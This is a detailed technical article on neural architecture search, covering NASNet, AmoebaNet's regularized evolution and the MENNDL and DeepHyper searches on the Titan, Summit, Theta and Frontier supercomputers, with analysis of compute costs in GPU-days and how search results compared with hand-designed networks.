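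The controller was again an LSTM, which now made 50 choices per candidate, 25 for each cell. Zoph and colleagues replaced REINFORCE with proximal policy optimization, a related rule that they found faster and more stable. They also had the controller put network descriptions into a shared queue. Any GPU that finished a network took the next description, so a fast candidate no longer had to wait for seven slower ones. The controller was updated after every 20 results, for a total of 1,000 updates over the search.

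Zoph and colleagues trained 20,000 small networks, with only two normal cells in each stack, for 20 epochs each. This search took four days on 450 GPUs according to the paper's appendix, or 500 according to the main text. They then trained the 250 best candidates to convergence on CIFAR-10 and picked the final cells from those, because 20 epochs on a small network give only a rough idea of how good a cell is.

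On ImageNet, the largest NASNet classified 82.7% of the images correctly with its first guess, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published hand-designed network. SENet, a hand-designed network that was unpublished at the time, had the same accuracy but needed 42.3 billion multiply-add operations per image, compared with NASNet's 23.8 billion. The accuracy advantage was larger for small networks. A NASNet small enough for phones reached 74.0%, while MobileNet and ShuffleNet, hand-designed networks that needed a similar amount of computation, reached 70.6% and 70.9%.

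The CIFAR-10 record owed more to the training method. A large NASNet had an error of 2.40% with cutout, which hides random patches of the training images. The previous record, also with cutout, was 2.56%. Without cutout, the hand-designed Shake-Shake network had a slightly lower error than a NASNet of about the same size, at 2.86% against 2.97%. NASNet also needed a new training technique that switches off random paths inside the cells more often as training goes on. The ImageNet results are better evidence of the cells' quality because NASNet's advantage there held across a wide range of network sizes.

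### AmoebaNet: evolution that retires the oldest candidate

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, searched for NASNet-style cells with a much simpler strategy. Their program keeps a population of 100 trained networks, which starts out random, and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw 25 networks at random from the population.
2. Copy the design of the most accurate one and make one small random change.
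3. Train the new network for 25 epochs and measure its validation accuracy.
4. Add it to the population and remove the oldest network.

The change either replaces one operation in a cell or redirects one of its inputs to a different earlier result. About 5% of the time, the program changes nothing and trains the same design again.

The sample size controls how strongly the search favours the best networks. With 25 draws from 100 networks, the best network in the population has a 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%, chance of becoming the parent. With a sample of 1, every network would be equally likely to become the parent, which amounts to a kind of random search.

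The new element was removing the oldest network. The standard version of this algorithm removes the least accurate network in the sample, so a very accurate one can stay in the population indefinitely. This is a problem because the same design can score differently each time it is trained, depending on its random starting weights, and a mediocre design with one lucky score may look like the best. If no other network beat that score, the lucky network would be the parent of about 22% of all later candidates, or more than 4,000 in a search of 20,000. When the program always removes the oldest network, the lucky one is gone after 100 steps and has, on average, at most about 22 children. Its design can survive only through descendants that also score well when the program trains them from scratch.

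Real and colleagues offered this explanation as a conjecture and tested it on a toy problem with no neural networks. The program had to find a string of zeros, and each string's score was its share of zeros plus a small random error, about as large as the noise they had seen in real training. Retiring the oldest candidates was never worse than the standard method and was clearly better for long strings. They also compared the two methods on real but tiny networks, and retiring the oldest gave significantly higher accuracy in four of five combinations of dataset and search space. The exception used a version of ImageNet on which the experiments were extremely short.

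The full-scale search trained 20,000 networks in about 7 days on 450 GPUs, or 3,150 GPU-days. Real and colleagues then enlarged the best 20 networks from each run and trained them for 600 epochs. The best of these, AmoebaNet-A, had a CIFAR-10 error of 3.34% ± 0.06%, compared with 3.41% for a NASNet of about the same size. Its ImageNet accuracy was 82.8%, also close to NASNet's 82.7%.

Real and colleagues also reported a new ImageNet record of 83.9%, which they reached by adding filters to their network until they ran out of memory. The enlarged network had 469 million weights, more than five times as many as the version that scored 82.8%. They did not enlarge NASNet in the same way, so the record is not evidence that evolution found a better cell.

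AmoebaNet-D, another member of the family, was partly designed by people. Real and colleagues identified which changes were still improving the networks late in a search, then made more of those changes by hand. AmoebaNet-D won a Stanford competition for the lowest training cost on ImageNet, at $49.30 for a network that had the right answer among its top five guesses 93% of the time. The runner-up, a hand-designed ResNet on the same hardware, cost about a fifth more.

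### How much the search strategy contributed

Zoph and Le compared their controller with random search on Penn Treebank. The controller found a better cell than random search did, and its top cells were also much better on average. They published no such comparison for CIFAR-10, the dataset they had used the 800 GPUs for.

Zoph and colleagues compared their controller with random search for the NASNet cells on CIFAR-10. The controller's best network was more than one percentage point more accurate than the best from random search, and the averages of its 5 best and 25 best networks were also higher. These accuracies were measured after 20 epochs of training, and the gap between fully trained networks could be smaller or larger.

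Real and colleagues made the most informative of the three comparisons. They ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, using the same code to build, train and test the networks, then fully trained the best networks from each run. Evolution was ahead early in the search. By 20,000 candidates, reinforcement learning had caught up, and both were better than random search. After full training, the evolved networks were about as accurate as those from reinforcement learning but needed fewer operations per image. They were more accurate than the networks from random search at a similar number of operations.

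Real and colleagues suspected that the evolved networks needed less computation to run because the search had favoured fast networks, although it was not designed to. When many GPUs work in parallel without waiting for one another, a network that trains quickly enters the population sooner and can become a parent sooner. The researchers did not test this idea.

The researchers were comparing their own method, evolution, with a rival, reinforcement learning, so how they tuned each one matters. They tried five settings for evolution and eight learning rates for reinforcement learning, which had already had some tuning in the NASNet work, and they excluded all the tuning runs from the results. They acknowledged that more careful tuning might make reinforcement learning the better method, but said this would take many more experiments. Smaller tests on grey-scale images, run in five setups, gave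 similar results. Evolution was ahead in all five after 5,000 candidates and equal or better at the end of the search.

Both strategies did better than random sampling, and they ended with similar accuracy. Real and colleagues noted that the two seemed to be approaching the same maximum accuracy. The search space and the method of training candidates, which were the same for both, probably affected that maximum more than the strategy did. The choice of strategy mattered more for a search on a smaller budget, because evolution found good networks earlier.

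### GPU-days that became GPU-hours

Zoph and Le reported how many GPUs they used but not for how long. The usual figure of 28 days comes from the NASNet paper. In a footnote, Zoph and colleagues multiply 800 GPUs by 28 days and give the result as "22,400 GPU-hours" instead of GPU-days. Xu and colleagues later repeated this error. The same footnote lists NASNet at 2,000 GPU-hours, for 500 GPUs over four days. The correct figure is 2,000 GPU-days, or 48,000 GPU-hours.

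The error understates the compute used in both searches by a factor of 24. A single GPU would need about 61 years to complete 22,400 GPU-days of work, but only a little over two and a half years for 22,400 GPU-hours.

Other papers also misreported the compute that searches used. In the abstract of *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours*, Dong and Yang (2019) write that conventional searches take "more than 3000 GPU hours". But one of their tables lists AmoebaNet at 450 GPUs for 7 days, which is 3,150 GPU-days, or 75,600 GPU-hours. Another lists the Penn Treebank search at 10,000 GPU-days, although that search ran on CPUs.

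*NSGA-Net* (Lu, Whalen and colleagues, 2018) uses the right unit but lists the 2016 search at 3,150 GPU-days, which is the figure for AmoebaNet's search and about a seventh of the correct number. *EcoNAS* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues) describes the 2016 search as taking up to hundreds of GPU-days.

Other papers got the arithmetic right. The survey *AutoML* (2019) lists NASNet at 2,000 GPU-days. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018), which Zoph and Le co-wrote, gives NASNet 32,400 to 43,200 GPU-hours, based on 450 GPUs running for three to four days. Zoph and Le were also behind the original figure.

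### The cost of one candidate

Dividing each total by the number of networks gives the average compute per candidate. The table gives a range where sources report different figures. Dong and Yang, for example, give 21 to 28 days for the 2016 search.

| | Zoph and Le | NASNet | AmoebaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 12,800 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Epochs per candidate | 50 | 20 | 25 |
| GPUs | 800 (K40) | 450 or 500 (P100) | 450 (K40) |
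| Days | 21 to 28 | 3 to 4 | about 7 |
| GPU-days | 16,800 to 22,400 | 1,350 to 2,000 | 3,150 |
| GPU-days per candidate | 1.3 to 1.75 | 0.07 to 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Time on a single GPU | 46 to 61 years | 4 to 5 years | 9 years |

The figure of 1.75 GPU-days (42 hours) per candidate in the 2016 search is an upper estimate. If the search took 21 days instead of 28, the figure falls to 1.3 GPU-days. It also includes the time that GPUs spent waiting for the slowest network in their group of eight. If the 28 days covered more than one of the versions that Zoph and Le tried, each candidate took even less GPU time.

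NASNet's search trained more than 1.5 times as many candidates as the 2016 search in roughly a tenth of the GPU-days. Zoph and colleagues called their procedure about 7 times more efficient, which is the ratio of 28 days to 4. In GPU-days the ratio is 11 or 12. But NASNet's search ran on newer chips, and Real and colleagues note that a P100 can be twice as fast as a K40. If it was twice as fast here, NASNet's search used about a sixth as much computation.

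The difference in chips also explains why AmoebaNet appears to have used more compute than NASNet. 3,150 GPU-days on K40s, which run at half the speed, would equal about 1,600 on P100s, which is within the range for NASNet.

AmoebaNet and the 2016 search used the same model of GPU, so they are easier to compare. Each candidate took up to 11 times less GPU time in the AmoebaNet search. Halving the number of epochs accounts for a factor of 2, and the rest must come from networks that need less computation and from less waiting. The first version of the 2016 search had no strides or pooling, so every layer processed the image at full size. A network made of cells shrinks the image at each reduction cell, so its later layers need less computation unless they have many more filters.

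Short training runs can rank the candidates in the wrong order. Zhou and colleagues trained 50 random cell-based networks in full and under 200 settings that used less computation, then measured how closely each setting reproduced the final ranking. The settings they took from NASNet and AmoebaNet, with 20 and 25 epochs, were less consistent than many of the others. The setting they recommend trains for 60 epochs, but with far fewer filters and with images of only 8 × 8 pixels. By their formula, it needs about 85 times fewer operations than 20 epochs at full size. Google's searches could therefore have ranked candidates more reliably with less computation, at least for networks like these.

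MetaQNN, a reinforcement learning search by Baker and colleagues from the same period, ran on 10 GPUs for 8 to 10 days, compared with Zoph and Le's 800 GPUs, according to *Scalable Reinforcement Learning-based Neural Architecture Search* (2024). MetaQNN therefore used 80 to 100 GPU-days, and Google's 2016 search used at least 168 times as many. MetaQNN's best network was less accurate, with a CIFAR-10 error of 6.92% in Dong and Yang's table, against 4.47% for Zoph and Le before they added filters. The two searches used different spaces and training methods, so the extra computing may not account for the whole gap.

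The published totals leave out much of the computation behind the research. *Understanding and Simplifying One-Shot Architecture Search* notes that NASNet's 450 GPUs for four days covered only a single experiment. That figure may also exclude the final training of the 250 best NASNet candidates. If each network trained for 600 epochs, as in the final training for AmoebaNet, this added 150,000 epochs to the search's 400,000. Real and colleagues' comparison consisted of 15 full runs, five for each strategy. At 3,150 GPU-days per run, the comparison used 47,250 GPU-days, or 129 years on one GPU, before any tuning or final training. This is more than twice the highest estimate for the 2016 search, but the figure usually given for AmoebaNet covers only one run.

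## Oak Ridge's searches on the Titan and Summit supercomputers

In 2017, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran an evolutionary search on about 18,000 GPUs, nearly all of those in the laboratory's Titan supercomputer. The largest of Google's searches used 800 GPUs at once. The Oak Ridge program, MENNDL (Multinode Evolutionary Neural Networks for Deep Learning), designed networks for scientific data.

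### Data without a ready-made network

Anyone who wants to classify photographs can start from a published network that researchers designed largely by experimenting on photographs. Young, Rose and colleagues (2017), in *Evolving Deep Networks Using HPC*, see no reason to believe that these designs are also the best for microscope images or neutrino detector output. The scientists who collect such data are often not experts in network design, and tuning a network by hand can take them months.

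MENNDL represents a network as a list of numbers in two parts. The first part covers layers that treat the data as an image, such as convolution and pooling, and the second covers the dense layers that turn the result into an answer. Each layer has an on/off switch, a type, an activation function and room for up to 11 settings, such as the filter size. A layer uses only the settings its type needs. Evolution can therefore change the number, order and type of the layers as well as their settings. When MENNDL builds a network, it restricts filter sizes to those that fit the data at that point in the network.

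Each layer in MENNDL's search space took its input only from the layer before it, so MENNDL could not produce the skip connections and branches common in networks for photographs. The search also did not vary the learning rate or other training settings.

### One network per node

An earlier version of the program waited for every network in a generation to finish training before it created the next generation. Training times differed so much that many nodes sat idle. In the 2017 version, one node runs the evolutionary algorithm while every other node trains one network at a time, sends back its accuracy and immediately takes the next network description from a queue.

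Once a third of the networks in the population have scores, the node that runs the evolution selects those with above-average accuracy, combines parts of their descriptions, makes random changes and adds the offspring to the queue. Breeding takes much less time than training, so the queue should never run empty.

This arrangement favours networks that train quickly, as Real and colleagues suspected of AmoebaNet's evolution. Young and colleagues saw that as an advantage.

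Titan had one GPU per node, so 18,000 nodes running for 24 hours used 432,000 GPU-hours, or 18,000 GPU-days. This is within the range of estimates for Zoph and Le's 2016 search. But each Titan run trained at least 500,000 networks, compared with Zoph and Le's 12,800, so each network on Titan trained for an average of only 30 to 50 minutes.

### Results on three datasets

Young and colleagues ran three 24-hour searches, each on a different dataset. The first dataset came from simulations of MINERvA, a neutrino experiment at Fermilab, and the network had to identify which of 11 regions of the detector a neutrino had hit. The second contained electron microscope images of cells, in which the network had to mark the mitochondria. The third contained plots of how materials scatter neutrons, which the network had to sort into nine classes of physical model.

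| Task | Training examples | Networks tried | Accuracy of starting network | Accuracy of best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrino collisions | 800,000 | about 500,000 | 77.88% | 82.11% |
| Mitochondria | 300,000 | over 900,000 | 91.10% | 93.77% |
| Neutron scattering | 9,000 | nearly 700,000 | 68.71% | 76.07% |

The searches reduced the number of errors by 19%, 30% and 24%. A reduction is more impressive if the starting network was already good. Young and colleagues describe the starting network for mitochondria as the work of a human expert, but the one for neutrinos as a simple configuration. For mitochondria, they also used the same validation images to choose the best network and to measure its accuracy, so that figure is probably a little inflated.

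The best network for neutron scattering had a dropout layer very close to the input, though designers usually put dropout near the end. Young and colleagues think the early dropout helped because the dataset was so small, and hiding random parts of the data works like adding more varied examples.

In the mitochondria search, the first three generations after the starting network were random variations of it and improved accuracy only a little. Accuracy jumped in the fourth generation, the first produced by selection and crossover, which suggests that evolution did better than random search. In the neutron search, by contrast, the best network was a mutation of the starting network, made without crossover. The other two searches averaged 19,000 to 25,000 networks per generation. If the neutron search had generations of similar size, its best network was among the first 75,000 or so, and more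 than 600,000 later candidates failed to improve on it.

### Whether a smaller search would have been enough

The Titan runs occupied 96% of the machine's GPUs, so an architecture search can fill a supercomputer. The runs don't show that a search needs one, because Young and colleagues didn't repeat any of the searches with fewer candidates. (A node can also be occupied without being busy. Researchers at Argonne measured how busy the nodes were on their Theta machine.) The mitochondria search found its best network after 11 hours and the neutrino search after 19, so a shorter run would have been enough for the mitochondria search. These times don't show how close a search a hundredth of the size would have come to the same results.

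*A Study of Complex Deep Learning Networks* (2017), which describes an early use of MENNDL on Titan, argues that automatically finding an optimal network for MNIST requires a supercomputer, though it concedes that recognising the dataset's handwritten digits does not. However, Titan was far too small to find the single best network in a large space, and finding a good one may not require a search on Titan's scale.

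The MINERvA physicists later used MENNDL on a smaller scale. *Vertex finding in neutrino-nucleus interaction* (Akbar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) describes a search that tried about 10,000 networks in 12 hours on 500 Titan nodes, using 1/72 of the computing in one of the 2017 runs. The physicists picked nine of these networks, trained them for 20 epochs and compared the best with one they had tuned by hand over several months.

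The network MENNDL found had an accuracy of 74.5%. The hand-designed network, with the same structure, reached 76.2% in one software package and 72.6% in another, so the choice of software made more difference than the choice of design. MENNDL trained its networks in the second package, which makes 72.6% the fairer comparison. Its network also had only 1.6 million weights, while the hand-designed one had 12.1 million. These accuracies are not comparable with the 82.11% from 2017, because the newer task had 67 possible answers instead of 11. The results still show that a much smaller search could match months of expert work.

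The physicists were attracted to a large machine mainly for its speed. Gabriel Perdue of Fermilab said that Titan could "bring the time to solution down to something practical", as quoted in the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *ORNL-designed algorithm leverages Titan to create high-performing deep neural networks*. On eight GPUs of the same speed, one of the 2017 runs would have taken more than six years, and the smaller search would have taken a month.

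### Two million networks, and an exaflop

In 2018 the Oak Ridge team moved to Summit, a new supercomputer with six much faster GPUs in each node. They used MENNDL to find a network that could spot atomic defects in a single layer of tungsten disulphide. The team trained the candidate networks on tiles cut from one frame of a scanning transmission electron microscope recording.

According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Microscopy Images put Deep Learning Code to the Test*, the program analysed more than 2 million networks in 4 hours. Each GPU analysed about 37 an hour, or one every 97 seconds on average, compared with 2 an hour on Titan. A laboratory summary reports that the search used 18,000 GPUs, which would make 3,000 GPU-days, and reached a validation accuracy of 99.51% after 65 generations.

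The team then used the final network to find defects in two later frames of the same film. The laboratory described the network's performance as at least as good as a human expert's, but its article gives no accuracy for a hand-designed network on the same frames, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Frames from the same film are also a fairly easy test of whether a network works on new data.

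The project attracted more attention for its computing speed. Patton, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *167-PFlops Deep Learning for Electron Microscopy*, measured 152.5 petaflops, or 152.5 quadrillion operations per second, on 25,200 GPUs. The 167 petaflops in the title is an estimate for the whole of Summit. Petaflops measure only the rate of computation, which can be high even when the network is useless.

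A year later, the team reached 1.3 exaflops (1,300 petaflops) on 27,510 GPUs in work on cancer images, reported in *Exascale Deep Learning to Accelerate Cancer Research* (Patton, Johnston and colleagues, 2019). They used a benchmark network built by hand instead of one found by the search. To build it, they tested about 10,000 combinations of layer settings to see which made the fullest use of the GPUs' matrix hardware, and chose from the fastest. They then ran a copy of the network on every GPU.

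The network the search found recognises immune cells that have moved into a tumour. It scored 0.83 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cells and false alarms, while a hand-tuned version of the image network Inception scored 0.87. But it processed 7,033 image patches per second, compared with Inception's 433. This trade-off was deliberate, since the search rewarded both speed and accuracy. The faster network cut the time a single GPU needed to analyse a whole microscope slide from 8 minutes to about 30 seconds, a useful gain for hospitals without a supercomputer.

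### 204 GPUs for one candidate

MENNDL gave each candidate one GPU and a short training run. Finkler, Merler and colleagues (2020), a group mostly from IBM, used Summit in almost the opposite way in *Large Scale Neural Architecture Search with Polyharmonic Splines*. They searched for a network to classify ImageNet22K, a collection of 14 million photographs in 21,841 categories. They found short training runs misleading, because small networks learned faster at first and larger ones overtook them only near the end. Training one candidate properly, even on half of the photographs, took about 2,500 GPU-hours, or 15 weeks on one GPU.

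They therefore spread each training run over 204 GPUs, which cut the training time to about 12 hours. Each GPU held a copy of the network and processed 32 images per step. The GPUs then pooled their weight adjustments over Summit's fast connections, which kept the copies identical.

The whole search tried 12 candidates and used about 30,000 GPU-hours, or 1,250 GPU-days. Evolution can do little with 12 candidates, so Finkler and colleagues estimated the accuracy of the networks they had not trained by interpolation. They started from an existing family of networks and varied only three numbers: the width of the network and two ratios that determine how it divides its work between a coarse and a fine version of the image. If x stands for these settings, the predicted accuracy is

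s(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ ‖x − xⱼ‖³ + p(x),

where xⱼ are the settings of the j-th trained network, ‖x − xⱼ‖ is the distance between the two sets of settings, and p is a polynomial. The coefficients make the surface pass exactly through every measured accuracy while bending as little as possible in between. The program finds the highest point on the surface, trains the network with those settings, adds the result and fits the surface again. It stops when the prediction and the measurement agree.

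For d settings, the method starts with 2d + 3 networks. One has every setting at its maximum, one has every setting at its minimum, and one is in the middle. Each of the others has one setting at one extreme and the rest at the opposite extreme. A search over three settings therefore starts with nine networks, however many values each setting can take. Finkler and colleagues counted at least 539 combinations in their space. Training all of them would take 1.35 million GPU-hours (the paper's figure of 13.47 million is ten times too high).

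The first predictions can be far off. In a test with eight settings on the smaller ImageNet, the first surface predicted 85.1% accuracy for its best network, which reached 76.4%. The second predicted 80.9% for a network that reached 77.8%. The third predicted 79.3%, close to the measured accuracy of a neighboring network.

Interpolation also assumes that a small change in a setting causes a small change in accuracy. This is plausible for width or depth but not for layer type, because there is nothing halfway between a convolution and a pooling layer. The method therefore suits a much narrower search than MENNDL's.

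On ImageNet22K, doubling the width raised accuracy by about two percentage points, and the other two settings hardly mattered. Since the best networks were at the upper limit for width, the researchers then tried tripling it, which gave the best result of the search. When trained on the full dataset, the recommended network reached 40.03% accuracy, while a deeper hand-designed network from the same family reached 39.7%. The recommended network also needed about 1.6 times as many operations per image, so the small gain may simply reflect its size.

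### After Titan and Summit

Both machines have since been retired. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Farewell Titan* (2019) gave Titan's closing date as 1 August 2019, and Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024* reported the plan to retire Summit that month. General Motors took out the first commercial licence for MENNDL to assess whether it could speed up work on driver assistance, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *ORNL licenses AI system to General Motors to improve automotive navigation* (2021).

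Large searches continue on newer machines with other software. *Aurora* (2025), a description of Argonne's current supercomputer, recommends running many independent training jobs at once for hyperparameter searches. At Oak Ridge, Lupo Pasini, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Exascale Multi-Task Graph Foundation Models for Imbalanced, Multi-Fidelity Atomistic Data*, searched for networks that predict the energies of molecules and materials and the forces on their atoms. They used Frontier, Summit's successor, for ten runs of 6 hours on 8,192 GPUs each. That makes 20,480 GPU-days, more than one of the Titan runs, and on much faster chips. (They count eight GPUs per node. *When Does Global Attention Help?* (2025), another study that chose its networks by a search on Frontier, counts four, because each card contains two processors.)

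The Frontier search used both kinds of parallelism. Each candidate trained on 2,048 GPUs, four candidates ran at a time, and a new one started whenever another ended, much as in MENNDL. The ten runs used only 10% of the data but still got through just 574 candidates, of which 186 completed their 20 epochs. Each run searched within one of six known types of network, varying its depth, width and other settings.

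A network type called DimeNet had the lowest validation loss at the end of the search. Lupo Pasini and colleagues then trained the best network from each of four types for the same amount of time on 16,384 GPUs. They chose PaiNN, which had come third in the search, because it was the only one to complete 100 epochs.

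## Argonne's searches on the Theta supercomputer

DeepHyper, the program that ran the Frontier search, comes from Argonne National Laboratory. Balaprakash and colleagues added architecture search to it in 2019 and tested it on Theta, an Argonne supercomputer with 4,392 nodes. Each node had a 64-core Intel processor and no GPU. Their largest runs used 1,024 nodes for six hours.

### Three cancer tasks

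The researchers searched for networks for three tasks that already had hand-designed networks. In Combo, the network predicts how much a line of tumour cells will grow under a pair of drugs, with 248,650 training examples. In Uno, it predicts the effect of different doses of a single drug, with 9,588 training examples. In NT3, it distinguishes tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, with only 1,120 training examples.

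Each candidate trained on one node, for one epoch and at most ten minutes. On Combo, it used only 10% of the training data. One epoch meant only about 97 weight adjustments on Combo, 300 on Uno and 56 on NT3. For Combo and Uno, the score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For NT3, it was accuracy. After each search, the researchers trained the 50 best networks for 20 epochs on all the data, using a separate GPU cluster.

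The search strategy resembled Zoph and Le's. Many copies of a controller, which Balaprakash and colleagues call agents, each proposed a group of networks and learned from the scores. The agents used proximal policy optimization, the rule from the NASNet search, which maximises

J = the average of min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A).

Here r is the new probability of a choice divided by its old probability, and A is the network's score minus the score that a second network, the critic, predicted. The clip function keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. If a choice led to a better score than expected, J rises as the choice becomes more likely, but stops rising once its probability is 20% above the old value. This limits how much an agent changes in response to a single batch whose scores were high by chance.

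### Waiting for the slowest network

Balaprakash and colleagues compared two ways of combining what the agents learned. In the synchronous version (A2C), a central server waits for an update from every agent, averages the updates and sends the result to all of them. The agents stay identical, but none can propose new networks until the slowest network of the whole batch has finished.

In the asynchronous version (A3C), the server averages the updates it has received recently and sends back the average immediately. An agent still waits for its own group of networks, but not for the other agents. But some updates come from outdated controller weights, as in Zoph and Le's search, and this gets worse as the number of agents grows.

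Waiting for slow networks can leave nodes idle most of the time. In an invented example, 95% of networks train in 2 minutes and the other 5% take 10, for an average of 2.4 minutes. If 231 nodes all wait for one another, nearly every batch contains a slow network and lasts 10 minutes, so the nodes are busy 24% of the time. If the nodes work in groups of 11 and wait only for others in their group, 57% of the batches contain no slow network and last 2 minutes. The average batch then takes about 5.4 minutes, and the nodes are busy 44% of the time.

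The main comparison on Theta used 256 nodes, of which 21 ran agents, 231 ran workers (11 per agent), one handed out jobs and three were spare. Under synchronous updates, the share of busy workers rose to 100% at the start of each batch and fell to zero by the end. Random search, in which each agent also waited for its own group of workers, kept an average of about 75% of the workers busy on Combo and 90% on Uno, because training times varied less on Uno.

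The asynchronous search's use of the machine started at similar levels but declined later, partly because the agents were converging on particular designs. They increasingly proposed networks they had already scored, and DeepHyper reused the old score instead of training the network again. On the smaller Combo space and on NT3, the search stopped after 250 and 285 minutes, respectively, because every agent was proposing the same design.

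Asynchronous updates also gave better results. The asynchronous search reached an R² of 0.5 on Combo in about 70 minutes and 0.4 on Uno in about 35 minutes. The synchronous search eventually reached the same levels on both but did poorly on NT3. Random search never improved. In ten repetitions of the asynchronous search on the smaller Combo space, the scores differed widely at first, but nearly all ended close to 0.5.

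### More agents or more workers

A search on 1,024 nodes could either keep 21 agents and give each 47 workers, for a total of 987 workers, or use 85 agents with 11 workers each, for a total of 935. The arrangement with 85 agents had fewer workers but made better use of the machine. It kept about the same share of nodes busy as on 256 nodes, whereas larger groups left more nodes idle because a group of 47 is more likely to include a neural network that is slow to train. In the invented example, groups of 47 would be busy only 26% of the time.

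The larger run also found more good networks for Combo. Of the 50 networks that the researchers trained in full after the 256-node search, five had an R² no more than 1% below the hand-designed network's, and one of these five had a higher R². After the search with 85 agents, nine networks were no more than 1% below, and four of those had a higher R² than the hand-designed network.

Theta had four times as many nodes, but its operators allowed only 1,000 programs to launch at once. Each candidate was launched separately, so 935 workers were close to the limit.

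In six hours, 935 workers could each complete 36 full-length evaluations of ten minutes, or 33,660 in total. The larger Combo space contains 3.0 × 10^45 networks by direct count, so that is about one in 10^41 of them. The real number of evaluations may have been higher, because networks that finished early freed their nodes sooner, but even a thousand times as many would be a negligible share.

Measured in GPU time, the search was fairly small. The hand-designed Combo network took 2,215 seconds to train on one Theta node and 705 seconds on one K80 GPU, so a node was about a third as fast. At that rate, 1,024 nodes running for six hours correspond to about 81 GPU-days, close to what MetaQNN used and about a fortieth of the AmoebaNet search. The conversion is based on a single network, but it suggests that ten such GPUs could have done the same work in roughly eight days.

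### How short training changed the results

Balaprakash and colleagues repeated the larger Combo search on 256 nodes with 20%, 30% and 40% of the training data, still training each candidate for one epoch with a limit of ten minutes. With 10% to 30% of the data, the search found high-scoring networks within 80 minutes. With 40%, many candidates reached the time limit, and the scores took 80 minutes to rise above zero. The agents then learned to propose networks that could finish training, and after 160 minutes their scores had caught up with those of the other searches.

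The networks they found differed, however. With 10% of the data, training rarely reached the time limit, and the best networks often took longer to train in full than the hand-designed one. As the share of data grew, the best networks tended to have fewer weights and train faster. A time limit can therefore favor small, fast-training networks even if the score doesn't reward size or speed. Real and colleagues had suspected a similar effect in AmoebaNet's evolution. The effect may suit people who want small networks, but it can make the search miss a large network that would have been more accurate with enough time.

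Very short training also made the scores unreliable. On NT3, two agents sometimes trained the same architecture from different random starting weights and got accuracies as far apart as 1.0 and 0.4. With only 56 weight adjustments, the starting weights could affect accuracy more than the architecture did. DeepHyper made this worse by storing each agent's scores, so an agent that got 1.0 by luck would get it again whenever it proposed that architecture. Other agents could get different scores for the same architecture, so the NT3 search kept oscillating towards the end.

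Longer training can also change which designs dominate an evolutionary search. In *Understanding Patterns of Deep Learning Model Evolution in Network Architecture Search*, Underwood, Madhastha and colleagues (2023) ran DeepHyper on a space of small image networks, training candidates for either 50 or 150 epochs. For the first decision in the network, one option dominated with 50 epochs and a different one with 150. Evolution can amplify early chance differences, so training length may not fully explain the change.

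### Results against the hand-designed networks

The table compares the best network from the asynchronous searches with the hand-designed network for each task. Training times are for one K80 GPU. The score is R² for Combo and Uno, and accuracy for NT3.

| Task | Design | Weights | Training time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combo | By hand | 13.8 million | 705 s | 0.926 |
| Combo | Search | 1.9 million | 283 s | 0.930 |
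| Uno | By hand | 19.3 million | 165 s | 0.649 |
| Uno | Search | 1.7 million | 64 s | 0.729 |
| NT3 | By hand | 96.8 million | 248 s | 0.986 |
| NT3 | Search | 0.12 million | 17 s | 0.989 |

The savings in size are much larger than the gains in accuracy. NT3 has 280 validation samples, so accuracies of 0.986 and 0.989 differ by only one correct answer, 276 versus 277. The gain on Combo is also tiny. Balaprakash and colleagues appear to have used the same validation data to guide the search and to compare the final networks, which gives the search a slight advantage and could account for both gains.

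Uno is the exception, because the gain there is large. More than 40 of the 50 networks that the researchers trained in full beat the hand-designed one. But when they searched a larger space for Uno, accuracy fell considerably. They attribute this to networks with too many weights for so little data.

The network the search found for NT3 has 800 times fewer weights than the hand-designed one, partly because the original was oversized, with 97 million weights for 1,120 training examples. Nobody tested whether a person trying to shrink the hand-designed networks could have done as well. Balaprakash and colleagues estimate that designing the originals had taken days to weeks, compared with six hours for a search.

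### Evolution on sea temperatures

A year later, Maulik, Egele and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Architecture Search for Geophysical Emulation*, added AmoebaNet-style evolution to DeepHyper and searched for networks that forecast sea surface temperature. A statistical method first compressed each weekly map of the world's oceans to five numbers, which kept about 92% of the variation. The network then took eight weeks of these numbers as input and predicted the numbers for the next eight weeks.

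The search space consisted of stacks of up to five LSTM layers, with nine yes-or-no decisions about skip connections. Maulik and colleagues give its size as 8,605,184, which equals 7^5 × 2^9. However, they list only six options per layer (five sizes and "do nothing"), which would give a size of 6^5 × 2^9 = 3,981,312.

Argonne's researchers compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search in three-hour runs, training each candidate for 20 epochs on one node. On 128 nodes, evolution reached an R² of 0.96 within 50 minutes, while reinforcement learning took 160 minutes to reach a similar level. Random search stayed between 0.93 and 0.94. The table shows how well each strategy used the machine.

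| Nodes | Evolution: share busy | Networks | Reinforcement learning: share busy | Networks | Random: share busy | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.91 | 2,093 | 0.59 | 1,066 | 0.91 | 1,780 |
| 128 | 0.92 | 8,068 | 0.53 | 4,740 | 0.92 | 7,267 |
| 512 | 0.96 | 33,748 | 0.54 | 16,335 | 0.87 | 26,559 |

In the evolutionary search, nodes never have to wait, because a node that finishes training one network can mutate an earlier one and start again. Evolution also trained more networks than random search in the same time, probably because it increasingly selected small ones. With reinforcement learning, nearly half the machine's capacity was lost to waiting because Maulik and colleagues used synchronous updates. They chose these based on other research, although asynchronous updates had done better in the 2019 tests on Theta. The comparison therefore reflects both the search strategy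 and the waiting, and reinforcement learning might have come closer to evolution without the wait. Each result also comes from a single run, because repeating everything ten times would have taken 450 hours.

Unlike the cancer spaces, this one was small enough to search exhaustively on Theta. At the pace of random search on 512 nodes, training all 8.6 million networks would take about 40 days. On the whole machine, it would take under five days if the software scaled that far and the launch limit did not apply. The 128-node evolutionary search trained fewer than one in a thousand of them.

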